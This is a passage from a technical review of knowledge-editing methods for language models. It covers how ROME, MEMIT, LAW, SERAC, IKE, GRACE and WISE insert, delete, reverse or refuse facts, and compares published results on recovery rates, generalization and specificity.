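Wang and colleagues use the obvious estimate of the stored value v, which is the layer's current output, Wk. With v = Wk, the formula leaves the whole matrix unchanged, so W′k = Wk, just as removing a point that lies exactly on a fitted line doesn't move the line. A layer that has learned a fact perfectly would keep it even after someone removed it from the list, because the other pairs already determine the same matrix.

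Their method, LAW, therefore pushes the output away from its current value instead. Let K_w hold the keys of the facts to delete. LAW looks for the change Δ that maximizes

‖ΔK_w‖², subject to ‖ΔK‖² / ‖K‖² ≤ β

LAW maximizes the change in the layer's output for the unwanted facts while limiting the change for ordinary text. Its formula contains no new object. For a single fact, the solution is Δ = d(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where the column d has a fixed length but can point in any direction. This is ROME's update with d in place of the difference between the new value and the old one, so LAW also writes a value but doesn't specify which one.

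Wang and colleagues' method for removing facts worked only when it refined an edit that replaced the answer with a stand-in. When they started the optimization from random numbers, GPT2-XL still gave 88% of the answers it was supposed to lose on zsRE and 92% on CounterFact. When they started from MEMIT's edit to the end-of-text token, with the same β, these figures fell to 0.1% and 12.6%.

It does help as a refinement. The table shows how many of its original facts GPT-J still produced afterwards. The last row uses facts from Wikipedia.

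| Facts to delete | Number GPT-J knew | Left after MEMIT (%) | Left after LAW (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| zsRE | 1,951 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| CounterFact | 5,702 | 20.6 | 3.1 |
| Wikipedia | 40,182 | 25.4 | 13.9 |

Deleting tens of thousands of facts from GPT-J with LAW did surprisingly little damage, lowering its average score on three general language tasks from 65.6% to about 64%. But the results may understate how many of those facts remain, because Wang and colleagues count a fact as present only if the answer appears in the first ten tokens the model generates, and a model can hold an answer without producing it.

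### What a deletion leaves behind

Patil and colleagues set a stricter test. They took 587 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew and that had one-token answers, deleted each one separately, and then tried to recover the answer. They counted a recovery as successful if the true answer was among 20 candidates. This is a reasonable standard for something like a phone number, because someone could try all 20.

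With ROME and the "dummy" target, the deletions succeeded by the usual measures. The edit score was 99.6%, and accuracy on random other facts fell by about half a percentage point. Yet Patil and colleagues recovered the deleted answer 38% of the time with access to the model's internals and 29% of the time with prompts alone.

The next table compares the stand-ins. The columns for access to internals give the more successful of two tests.

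| Target of the edit | ROME, with internals (%) | ROME, prompts only (%) | MEMIT, with internals (%) | MEMIT, prompts only (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "dummy" | 37.7 | 29.0 | 72.6 | 49.3 |
| A false answer | 99.8 | 20.1 | 98.8 | 36.4 |
| Lower probability for the old answer | 25.4 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 34.1 |
| No answer stands out, in intermediate layers too | 2.4 | 27.9 | 39.0 | 50.8 |

Replacing a fact with a false answer gives the least protection against attackers with access to the model's internals, although with ROME it gives the most protection against prompts. The weakness to internal access may arise because a model edited to answer "Portland" still favours cities, with "Seattle" close behind. Lowering the old answer's probability leaves less for an attacker to find, but it reduced accuracy on neighbouring facts with the same answer by 8.7 points, compared with 3.8 for changing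 the answer to "dummy". Lowering the probability of "Seattle" for the Space Needle may therefore make the model worse at placing other things in Seattle.

The last row is an objective that Patil and colleagues propose. It spreads the model's predictions as evenly as possible over all tokens, both in the intermediate layers and at the end. This comes closest to the earlier definition of an empty slot, in which no particular object stands out. Used with ROME, it cut recovery with access to the model's internals from 38% to 2.4%, but recovery from prompts alone stayed near 28%.

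Deletions do not carry over reliably to other phrasings, and this proved harder to fix. Patil and colleagues tried including rewordings of the prompt in the edit, but this helped only when they made the edits much stronger, and accuracy on neighbouring facts then fell by 27.8 points. Some of the remaining 28% may be lucky guesses that a model would make even if it had never learned the fact, since 20 candidates cover a good share of the plausible answers to a question about someone's native language. But lucky guesses can't explain why MEMIT's deletions were so much easier to undo than ROME's on the same facts. MEMIT's edits were also somewhat weaker, which Patil and colleagues suggest as a possible reason.

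Part of the old fact remains outside the layers that these methods edit. ROME and MEMIT change only MLP weights, but Geva and colleagues found that some attention heads also hold links between subjects and attributes. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, found signs of this in newer models after edits. In some contexts, an edited model went back to its old answer, which certain attention heads in the later layers were still supplying. When Xie and colleagues switched these heads off in a ROME-edited Llama 3 model, the old answer's average probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%.

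They also found a similar pattern in a smaller Llama model after unlearning. Removing a few components of such heads lowered the probability of the supposedly forgotten answer from 54.0% to 29.0%.

In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, ROME-edited models gave the old answer in 55% of cases and AlphaEdit-edited models in 73%, but they had selected cases in which a model reverted after an edit. The contexts also mentioned the old answer, so the model may sometimes have copied it from the prompt. The experiments with attention heads are better evidence than these rates that something of the old fact survives.

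A deletion can also leave behind other facts that reveal the answer. A model that no longer completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" may still name the tower when asked for Seattle's best-known landmark, because ROME edits a fact in only one direction. It may also give the tower's county or the nearest monorail station. In Luo and colleagues' tests on 13 models, AlphaEdit sometimes changed related facts that should have stayed the same, while the unlearning method's changes often failed to spread beyond the target. If the fact to be deleted is an address, the failure to spread could be the more serious problem.

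### Undoing an edit

Locate-then-edit methods can delete one kind of fact exactly, namely a fact that they inserted themselves. ROME's update is an addition to the old matrix, so a user who has kept a copy of it can subtract it:

W = Ŵ − Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

This restores the original weights if no other edit has changed them since. No such record exists for a fact the model learned in training.

Even without a copy of the original weights, ROME edits are fairly easy to undo. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, reversed edits using only the edited weights, with no information about which fact had changed. They made 310 single edits to CounterFact facts and checked whether reversing each one restored the model's original next token. At best, it did in 94% of cases for GPT2-XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5. The method works because the update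 stands out enough from the rest of the edited matrix for most of it to be removed. It was better at removing the new answer than at restoring the old one.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, made 100 CounterFact edits to a model, then reversed 50 of them while trying to keep the other 50. Reversing edits selectively is a useful kind of deletion, for example when someone has planted false facts in a model that also contains legitimate updates. The table shows how often the next token matched the unedited model's for the reversed facts, and the edited model's for the facts they wanted to keep.

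| Model and editor | Reversed facts, before (%) | Reversed facts, after (%) | Kept edits, after (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT2-XL, ROME | 21 | 96 | 74 |
| Llama3-8B, ROME | 28 | 76 | 84 |
| Llama3-8B, MEMIT | 21 | 59 | 55 |
| Llama3-8B, AlphaEdit | 26 | 50 | 57 |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit spread each edit over several layers, which probably explains why their edits were harder to reverse. Patil and colleagues' finding that MEMIT's deletions left more of the answer in the model is compatible with this. Reversing an edit depends on separating the update from the old weights, but an answer can leak from the edited model without that separation.

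Being able to reverse an edit helps with repairing a model, but it also means that an edit may not keep an address hidden. Both studies reversed edits that replaced one object with another. A refusal edit uses the same kind of update, so it's probably reversible too, though neither experiment tested that. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) also show, in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, that comparing a model's weights before and after an edit can reveal the subject of the edit.

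### Editing to a refusal

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, treat unlearning as an edit that replaces a fact's object with a refusal, and compare editors with methods designed for unlearning. KnowEdit's deletion test, in which ROME had done much better than MEMIT, also used refusals but scored the refusal itself. Li and colleagues instead measured how much of the true answer was left.

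Their main experiment used 217 questions about well-known facts, which the models had learned in pretraining. Llama2-7B had to forget the answers to 40 of them and retain the rest. The scores are ROUGE-1 recall, the share of words in the true answer that also appear in the model's answer. The unedited model scored 0.82. GRACE and WISE are memory-based editors. Gradient difference trains a model away from the facts to forget and on facts to keep, and DPO trains it to prefer "I don't know" answers.

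| Method | Forgotten facts | Forgotten facts, reworded | Retained facts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Forty consecutive edits with ROME broke the model, as did forty with MEMIT. ROME's excellent score on forgetting is misleading because the model lost nearly everything else too. GRACE left the retained facts alone but removed few of the targeted facts, and almost none when the question was reworded. AlphaEdit best balanced forgetting and retention. It beat both dedicated unlearning methods, even though one of them, gradient difference, trains on examples of what to keep.

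A model edited with AlphaEdit can forget an answer without learning to refuse politely. In one example, it produced a strange string of times instead. Li and colleagues got better refusals by having the model write one for each question beforehand, such as an apology for not knowing who wrote Harry Potter. Twenty volunteers found the resulting answers more relevant to the question, and rated AlphaEdit's as more trustworthy but WISE's as slightly less so.

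The refusal target also made it possible to rescue ROME and MEMIT. Ordinary edits each have a different new object, but many deletions can share one refusal. Li and colleagues joined several questions into one and edited the combined text to a single "I don't know". They scored the result as

1 − ROUGE on forgotten facts + ROUGE on retained facts

so that 2 is perfect, and 1 means that the model is either broken or has forgotten nothing. With 80 facts to forget, ROME and MEMIT scored about 1.0 when they edited the facts separately. Merging five questions at a time left only 16 edits, and the scores rose to 1.62 for ROME and 1.63 for MEMIT, against 1.64 for AlphaEdit and 1.60 for gradient difference.

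Making fewer edits explains why the models kept working, but not why they forgot the facts. A ROME edit writes one value for one key, and five unrelated questions have five subjects, and so five keys. The refusal may spill over from the edited key to the others, but then it's surprising that it doesn't also affect the retained facts. Whatever the reason, the trick suits deletion much better than insertion or modification, where the new object differs from fact to fact.

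Results were weaker on other models and other facts. On Llama3.1-8B, AlphaEdit's score for forgotten facts was 0.52, so about half the wording of the true answers remained. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama2-7B on PISTOL, a synthetic dataset about sales and employment contracts, until it answered perfectly, and then tried to make it forget 20 of the facts. AlphaEdit lowered the score for those facts to 0.05, but the score for retained facts fell to 0.25. WISE kept the retained score at 0.94 but left the forgotten score at 0.68. Gradient difference did better than either, with 0.25 for forgotten facts and 0.80 for retained ones.

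Li and colleagues suggest that models store pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently, and that editors suit the pretrained kind. That may be so, but the two datasets also differ in content. PISTOL's 400 questions cover only two types of contract, and the dataset links its facts in a graph. Its forgotten and retained facts are therefore much more alike than facts about authors and capital cities, and some probably share a subject. Facts that share a subject would also share a key, so AlphaEdit could hardly change one without changing the other. Fine-tuning a model on unrelated facts and repeating the test could separate these explanations.

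### Does a refusal count as deletion?

Li and colleagues argue that a refusal is a language model's equivalent of the empty set. Ideally, an unlearned model should behave like one retrained without the data in question, and a chat model that has never seen a fact normally says that it doesn't know. A refusal is also more honest than a false answer and more useful than random tokens.

Patil and colleagues disagree. They find it troubling if a model could describe how to make a biological weapon but merely refrains from answering. They also doubt that training a model to withhold private information would satisfy a law that requires removing it. Wang and colleagues think an editor should take the knowledge out of the weights, and that later instruction tuning can teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. Until then, a model that has lost the fact that OpenAI developed ChatGPT may well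 name another company when asked who made it.

The comparison with a retrained model is a good one, but it supports a stricter standard than Li and colleagues apply. A model that had never learned where the Space Needle is would not have attention heads that still supply "Seattle", and nobody could bring the answer back by undoing an edit. It would also behave differently. It would be odd for a model to know the tower's height, architect and year of opening but not its city, and a user could infer from a refusal on that one point that someone had removed something. A base model, without chat training, would probably guess rather than refuse, as it might guess "London" for the Harrow Spire.

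How much this matters depends on who has access to the model. If a company keeps the weights private, users see only the answers, so a refusal that held up under every phrasing would protect the information well enough. The 29% recovery rate suggests that these edits don't yet achieve that. Once the weights are public, a refusal protects much less, because anyone can examine the layers behind it. The law may not settle the matter soon because, as Patil and colleagues point out, "deleting" data has a clear meaning for a database but not for a language model.

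## Do SERAC and in-context editors need an existing fact?

SERAC and in-context editors don't change a model's weights. They store each new fact as text, which a model reads when a relevant question arrives. They compute no key or value, so they don't seem to need an old fact. Some definitions still include one. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, starts from a triple "encoded in the model's parametric memory", meaning its weights. But one could build its prompts just as easily for a triple the model has never seen.

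### SERAC: a memory, a classifier and a second model

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, introduced SERAC as a wrapper around an existing model, which they call the base model. The wrapper has three parts:

- The memory is a list of edits in plain text, such as "What city is the Harrow Spire in? Seattle".
- The scope classifier is a small network that takes one stored edit and one question, and estimates the probability that the edit affects the answer.
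- The counterfactual model is a second language model, often smaller than the base model. It reads an edit together with a question and answers as if the edit were true.

When a question x arrives, the classifier g scores it against every stored edit. Write z* for the edit with the highest score and h for the counterfactual model. SERAC's answer is then

h(z*, x) if g(z*, x) ≥ 0.5, and the base model's answer otherwise

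With an empty memory, the base model answers everything.

SERAC needs training before it can make edits. It trains on example edits, each paired with some questions the edit should affect and some it shouldn't. The classifier learns to distinguish the two groups, and the counterfactual model learns to produce the right answer from the edit and an affected question. Neither objective involves the base model's old answer. Mitchell and colleagues attached the same trained editor to T5 models of different sizes and got nearly identical results, which would be surprising if the editor depended on what each model had stored.

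The table shows their main results, with ten edits at a time. Edit success is measured on reworded questions as well as the original ones. The harder questions also cover the consequences of an edit and similar subjects. The lookup table stores each edit's hidden state and returns the new answer whenever a question's hidden state is close enough.

| Editor | Questions: edit success (%) | Unrelated answers changed (%) | Harder questions: edit success (%) | Unrelated answers changed (%) | Fact-checking: edit success (%) | Unrelated answers changed (%) |
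|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuning | 57.2 | 5.4 | 32.1 | 10.9 | 60.1 | 0.2 |
| MEND | 82.3 | 18.7 | 47.8 | 25.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 |
| Lookup table | 94.4 | 5.1 | 51.5 | 13.2 | 56.5 | 1.0 |
| SERAC's classifier, but the base model reads the edit | 48.7 | 3.0 | 27.8 | 2.7 | 62.7 | 1.0 |
| SERAC | 98.6 | 0.9 | 91.3 | 2.8 | 87.7 | 5.1 |

The last two rows show that giving a model the right text is not always enough to change its answer, though these are old results on small models. Both versions find the same edit, so the 50-point gap on ordinary questions comes from which model is given it. The counterfactual model, unlike the base model, had been trained to answer from edits.

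### IKE: teaching by demonstration

IKE needs no second model. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, put the new fact into the prompt, after a series of demonstrations that show the model how to treat such facts. Each demonstration consists of some other new fact, a question and the desired answer. There are three kinds:

- **Copy:** the question repeats the wording of the new fact, and the answer is the new object.
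- **Update:** the question rewords the new fact, and the answer is still the new object.
- **Retain:** the question is about something else, and the answer stays as it was. One example states that Messi plays tennis, then asks who produced Google and answers "Larry Page".

IKE uses a sentence encoder to turn the requested edit and each candidate demonstration in a training set into vectors, then selects the candidates closest to the edit. The encoded text contains the prompt, the new object and the old object. This is the only step in either editor that uses the old object, and it affects only the choice of demonstrations. A user could leave the old object out for an insertion.

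The results for GPT-J on CounterFact show what each part contributes:

| Method | Edit success (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No edit | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 |
| New fact in the prompt, no demonstrations | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| IKE with 32 demonstrations | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| IKE without copy demonstrations | 100 | 96.9 | 73.9 |
| IKE without update demonstrations | 100 | 73.8 | 83.4 |
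| IKE without retain demonstrations | 100 | 99.8 | 11.5 |
| IKE with randomly chosen demonstrations | 100 | 95.8 | 45.0 |
| ROME | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 |

Given only the new fact, GPT-J gives the new answer, but often for neighbouring subjects too. The retain demonstrations largely prevent this. Selecting demonstrations at random lowers specificity but leaves edit success at 100%, so a missing old object shouldn't stop an insertion from working. IKE also improved with scale, reaching 98.8% generalization and 85.1% specificity on the 175-billion-parameter OPT model.

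Zhang and colleagues used no demonstrations for in-context editing in KnowEdit, which may explain some of the method's low scores. Edit success on zsRE was 66.0%, whereas *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 99.6% for IKE with Llama-2-7B. The evaluations may differ in other ways, but a gap this large makes it doubtful that Llama 2's existing knowledge was the main problem.

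### Adding the Harrow Spire

A user inserts the Harrow Spire's city with SERAC by adding one line to the memory. When someone asks where the tower is, the classifier matches the question to that line and the counterfactual model answers "Seattle". The base model never processes the question, so it doesn't need a distinctive key for the name.

An in-context editor puts "The Harrow Spire is in Seattle" in the prompt before the question. The model has to match the name in the question to the same name a few words earlier, and attention can carry "Seattle" forward from there. Morand and colleagues' experiments suggest that models do this well, even with rare names. Consistent with this, Onoe and colleagues found that a definition in the prompt helped GPT-2 XL more with new entities than a ROME edit did.

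A prompt can also include the tower's city, height and architect in one paragraph, which avoids the conflict between edits that share a key. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses in-context editing partly for this flexibility, since MEMIT requires a fixed structure.

Both editors do need other knowledge. Suppose the new fact is that the Harrow Spire is in Seattle, and someone asks which state it is in. A model with the new fact in its prompt can combine it with the stored fact that Seattle is in Washington. SERAC sends the question to the counterfactual model, which must itself contain the fact about Seattle. If the counterfactual model is much smaller than the base model, it may lack that fact, and SERAC can't use the base model's knowledge because it has bypassed that model.

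### When the text contradicts the weights

Modification is harder for an in-context editor because the model has two possible answers. If the prompt places the Space Needle in Paris, the model can copy "Paris" or recall "Seattle". Earlier research identified attention heads that mainly pass on information from the prompt and others that mainly supply remembered facts. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a finding that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so strengthening one head may not reliably make a model follow the prompt.

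Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, tested directly whether a well-learned fact makes an edit harder. They labelled the entities mentioned in each Wikipedia passage, including those called only "the team" or "he", and then trained small language models on the passages. This let them count how many training steps included mentions of both a subject and a given object.

The editing test used a one-billion-parameter model and questions that it had answered correctly at some point in training. Up to 50 false answers were generated for each question, and the model was given prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". An edit succeeded if the model continued with "Rome".

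An existing fact makes edits harder for this editor. Edits worked best when the subject and the original answer had appeared together in only 1–10 training steps, and worse when they had done so in 100 or more. At the earliest checkpoint, when the model had learned least, 58–78% of edits succeeded. After about one pass through the training data, strongly associated facts had become much harder to change.

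By extension, insertion should be the easiest case. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because it included only facts the model had known at some point. It also measured associations in the training data without altering them, so something else about common facts might explain the result.

More surprisingly, the model also adopted a false answer more readily when that answer had rarely appeared with the subject. Ge and colleagues found roughly the opposite for ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2, where less likely new objects were harder to write. But how often two words appear together is a different measure from how likely one is as an answer, since Rome can often appear alongside France without being a likely answer to a question about France's capital. Perhaps a familiar pairing already has a meaning that competes with the new one.

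### Do larger models follow the prompt?

Results on larger models used to conflict. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, contrasts two studies. In one, which swapped names in existing passages so that the rest of the passage still fitted the old answer, models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time. In the other, which used fluent passages written to support the new answer, models followed the contradicting text about 96% of the time. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) mentions two other influences from earlier work, namely how prominent the subject is in the training data and how confidently the text states its claim.

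Jeripity Venkata then tested five large models on 450 questions, mostly about stable facts such as who directed a film. Each question followed a sentence that gave a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated that answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The subject's fame made little difference except for Llama 4 Maverick, which repeated the wrong answer in 94.7% of cases for obscure subjects and 72.0% for famous ones.

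The models resisted more when the conversation already contained their own answer, followed by "New source disagrees" and the false sentence. Claude then accepted the new answer 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. All five models were less likely to accept it if the subject was famous. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rate fell from 84.6% for the most obscure third of subjects to 53.8% for the most famous third.

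This agrees with Gottesman and colleagues' result, but it also suggests the obstacle is small in practice. An in-context editor normally places the new fact before the question, and in that position most of these models followed it almost every time. But the test only required the models to repeat a name, so it doesn't show that they would also reason correctly from the new fact.

Facts that change often may be an exception. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were harder to persuade about changeable or disputed facts than about stable ones, and that changeability predicted this better than popularity did. If that holds generally, it's inconvenient, because people mostly want to update facts that change. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring changeability by the number of Wikidata revisions,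 but revisions to a film's entry, for example, rarely reflect a change of director.

Gottesman and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. Facts were easier to edit if their model had switched between right and wrong answers on them during training. But a model can switch answers even on a stable fact, so both findings could be true.

SERAC largely avoids the conflict. Its counterfactual model may also have learned that the Space Needle is in Seattle, but it was trained on many examples in which the edit supplies the right answer.

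### Deleting a fact without changing the weights

To delete the Space Needle's city with SERAC, a user could store "What city is the Space Needle in? I don't know". An in-context editor could put the same instruction in the prompt. Both methods leave the base model's weights unchanged, so removing the line brings "Seattle" back. Zhang and colleagues count easy reversal as an advantage of in-context editing. It is one for ordinary updates, but a private address stays protected only as long as the text is stored. That text also names the person whose address it is meant to hide.

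The old answer can remain likely even with the edit in place. Zheng and colleagues counted an original fact as forgotten if its probability fell by more than half. On CounterFact, this happened for 99.3% of facts with ROME but only 50.5% with IKE. Retaining old facts makes IKE a poor tool for deletion, but Zheng and colleagues consider it an advantage, because a model that learns of a new president should still know who held the office in 2017.

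A user may also be able to override an in-context edit with an instruction. When Jeripity Venkata added "Use your own knowledge" to the prompt, the five models followed the false sentence in only 6–71% of cases, versus nearly 100% when told to rely on the document. The experiment used false answers, so a refusal might be easier or harder to override. A ROME edit doesn't have this particular weakness, because its new answer is in the weights with the model's other knowledge.

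In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues don't single out a cause for SERAC's score of zero on KnowEdit's deletion task. They conclude that current editors can't handle the task properly, and note more generally that SERAC's small second model is weak at generating text. When they analyzed errors on zsRE, SERAC tended to produce meaningless tokens. If it did the same here, it would score zero for failing to say "I don't know", whether or not it revealed the address.

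Alternatively, the classifier may have failed to match the questions to the stored edits, so the base model answered them. SERAC's perfect specificity on this task is compatible with that explanation, but it shows only that questions about other facts reached the base model.

A shortage of training examples could have caused either failure. The deletion task has 80, compared with 570 for recent facts and 10,000 for zsRE. MEND, which also has to train on example edits, scored zero too. But so did one version of fine-tuning that needs no such examples, so the shortage can't fully explain the low scores on this task.

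SERAC's design doesn't rule out refusals. Mitchell and colleagues used it to change a chatbot's opinions with instructions such as "Topic: bananas. Sentiment: negative", with 99.1% edit success. A counterfactual model that can learn to express a given opinion when instructed can presumably learn to say "I don't know". SERAC's score of zero on KnowEdit is therefore better evidence about how that version was set up than about memory-based deletion in general.

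### Retrieval errors

Keeping edits outside the weights prevents them from gradually damaging the model. SERAC gives the same result whether edits are stored one at a time or together, and Mitchell and colleagues saw almost no loss after 75 edits. Each edit takes about three kilobytes. But the memory can grow without limit, and an edit works only if the system finds the right entry.

On the harder questions, SERAC's classifier recognised 98.5% of simple rewordings but only 85.5% of questions about an edit's consequences. It rejected 96.7% of questions about similar subjects, such as one about the USS Sumner after an edit about the USS Lawrence, which is encouraging for new entities with familiar-sounding names. Fact-checking was harder because two claims may differ only in a number or a date, and the classifier rejected only 70.6% of the closest unrelated claims.

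SERAC's specificity also depends heavily on its training data. In KnowEdit, its specificity was perfect on recent facts but poor on zsRE. Zhang and colleagues also trained it on each set and tested it on the other. It scored 27.3% on recent facts after training on zsRE, and 79.0% on zsRE after training on recent facts. The low scores therefore seem to come mostly from training on zsRE, perhaps because its unrelated questions are too easy for the classifier to learn a precise boundary.

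IKE can fail when its demonstrations are poorly chosen. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a CounterFact edit that failed even on the original wording, probably because the retain demonstrations mixed facts about languages with facts about locations. The edit worked when a new retriever selected only facts about locations.

Retrieving an irrelevant text can also do harm. Jeripity Venkata cites a study of six models in which an unrelated passage before a question made them abandon their trained answer more than 60% of the time.

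### Long prompts and multi-step questions

IKE uses 32 demonstrations for a single edit, and they take up space in the prompt for every question. With only four demonstrations, generalization fell from 95.2% to 83.5% and specificity from 77.0% to 67.5%. Zheng and colleagues doubted that a prompt could hold many edits, and suggested storing them elsewhere and retrieving the relevant one. Newer models accept far longer prompts than GPT-J, but they still have to process the extra text.

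Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, timed ten zsRE edits on Llama3-8B. ROME took about 211 seconds to make the edits, while IKE needed no editing time. Answering took slightly longer with IKE (1.71 seconds) than with ROME (1.55 seconds).

Questions that depend on several edits are a bigger problem. Suppose the memory contains both the Harrow Spire's location and the name of Seattle's new mayor, and someone asks who is mayor of the city where the Harrow Spire stands. SERAC retrieves only one edit per question, so its counterfactual model would receive either the city or the mayor. The editor MeLLo instead splits the question into parts and retrieves an edit for each.

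Fu and colleagues instead trained models to reason step by step from retrieved facts. On MQuAKE's multi-step questions, their editor, CoT2Edit, scored 92.0% with Llama3-8B, compared with 65.4% for IKE and 73.6% for AlphaEdit. The comparison somewhat favors CoT2Edit, because its training data included reasoning for 2,000 MQuAKE entries.

CoT2Edit's training also helped with simpler edits, raising Llama3-8B's edit success on CounterFact from 55.1% to 93.6%. As with SERAC's second model four years earlier, training the model to use new facts mattered as much as putting them in the prompt.

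## Do GRACE and WISE need an existing fact?

GRACE and WISE also leave a model's original weights unchanged, but they store numbers rather than text. GRACE keeps vectors that replace a layer's output for certain prompts, and WISE keeps a second copy of one weight matrix. Neither editor uses the old object or looks for where the model stores a fact, but both rely on the model's activations, the vectors inside the network, to tell whether a new prompt is about an edited fact.

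### GRACE: a codebook of corrections

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, designed GRACE for models already in use, whose mistakes come to light one at a time. The user picks a layer, and GRACE attaches an empty codebook to it. Each entry in the codebook has four parts:

- The key is the vector that entered the layer when the model read the edited prompt.
- The value is the vector that should leave the layer instead of the normal output.
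- The radius sets how close another prompt's vector must be to the key.
- The label is the answer the user wants.

Write h for the vector that enters the layer at the last token of a prompt, kᵢ for the nearest key, and vᵢ and εᵢ for that key's value and radius. The layer then returns

vᵢ if ‖h − kᵢ‖ < εᵢ, and its normal output otherwise

To make an edit, GRACE compares h with the nearest key. The starting radius ε₀ is a setting that the user chooses.

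- **Add:** if the codebook is empty or the nearest key is more than εᵢ + ε₀ away, GRACE creates a new entry with radius ε₀.
- **Widen:** if the key is nearer than that and has the same answer, GRACE adds ε₀ to its radius.
- **Split:** if the key is nearer but has a different answer, GRACE creates a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

GRACE finds the value by gradient descent, usually taking 100 steps that make the new answer more likely, without using the old answer. It makes an edit only when the model's answer is wrong, which includes cases where the model has no answer as well as cases where its answer is outdated. Whether it adds an entry or widens one depends on what is already in the codebook, not on which facts the model already stores.

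GRACE puts its value at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, rather than at the subject's last token, as ROME does. This should help with unfamiliar names, because Ferrando and colleagues found that attribute-extracting heads attend less to them.

In Hartvigsen and colleagues' main test, GRACE made 1,000 zsRE edits to a small T5 model. Afterwards the model scored 96% on the edits, and its score on its original test questions had fallen only from 72% to 69%. GRACE needed just 137 entries. However, the edits consisted of 200 questions, each in five wordings. When GRACE replaced false sentences in biographies written by a language model, almost every edit needed its own entry.

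### Why GRACE misses rewordings

Later tests gave GRACE only one wording of each question, and it did much worse on other wordings. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared GRACE with its own editor on zsRE. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) repeated the comparison on newer models with up to 10,000 edits. Both studies made the edits one after another.

| Model and number of edits | Editor | Edit success (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) |
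|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-2-7B, 1 edit | GRACE | 99 | 36 | 100 |
| | WISE | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, 1,000 edits | GRACE | 93 | 8 | 100 |
| | WISE | 77 | 72 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 edits | GRACE | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| | WISE | 21 | 20 | 76 |

GRACE reproduces its edits well on these models, though it scored only 43% on a 32-billion-parameter model and 60% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. It hardly helps with reworded questions. LLaMA-2 scored 36% on these questions before any edit, so the 36% after one GRACE edit is probably no improvement.

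A made-up example shows how splitting causes this. Suppose keys have one component and the starting radius is 3. The first edit gives the Harrow Spire's city and has its key at 0. The second gives its architect and has its key at 3. The answers differ, so GRACE splits the entries and gives each a radius of 1.5. A reworded question about the city with its key at −2 would have matched the first entry before the split, but now it matches neither entry and the base model answers. Another rewording with its key at 2 is within 1.5 of the second key, so the model answers with the architect instead of the city.

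Wang and colleagues found that the radii shrank in LLaMA-2 over 15 edits. Generalization was low with every starting radius they tried, from 1 to 500. A small radius misses rewordings from the start, while a large one overlaps with other entries and soon gets split. They argue that in models that generate text from left to right, the last token's vector is a poor summary of a prompt's meaning, and that T5's encoder captures it better.

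Unless the scoring differed, some rewordings must have matched the wrong entry, because generalization fell from 36% to 8%. A rewording that matches no entry gets the base model's answer and should score about the same as before editing, so missed matches alone can't explain the drop.

Shared words are one likely cause. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". The same prompt about Portsmouth can be closer to the edited prompt than the rewording "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" is. In that case, no radius accepts the rewording and rejects the Portsmouth prompt. Across 500 CounterFact edits, the irrelevant prompt was closer than the rewording in 10% of cases for GPT2-XL, 11% for Llama-2-7B and 46% for T5-small. These figures come from an early layer, and the problem was generally worse in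 the middle layers.

With T5-small, GRACE scored 99% on reworded zsRE questions but only 14% on CounterFact. The low CounterFact score fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' explanation, since T5 has the encoder that should capture meaning better. The dataset seems to matter at least as much as the type of model.

HoReN keeps GRACE's codebook but changes how it matches prompts to entries. It first scales every key and query to length 1, so that only their directions count. With 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, this raised generalization from 7% to 33%. HoReN then moves the query a little towards the keys it most resembles:

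q_new = normalize(0.9 q + 0.1 q′)

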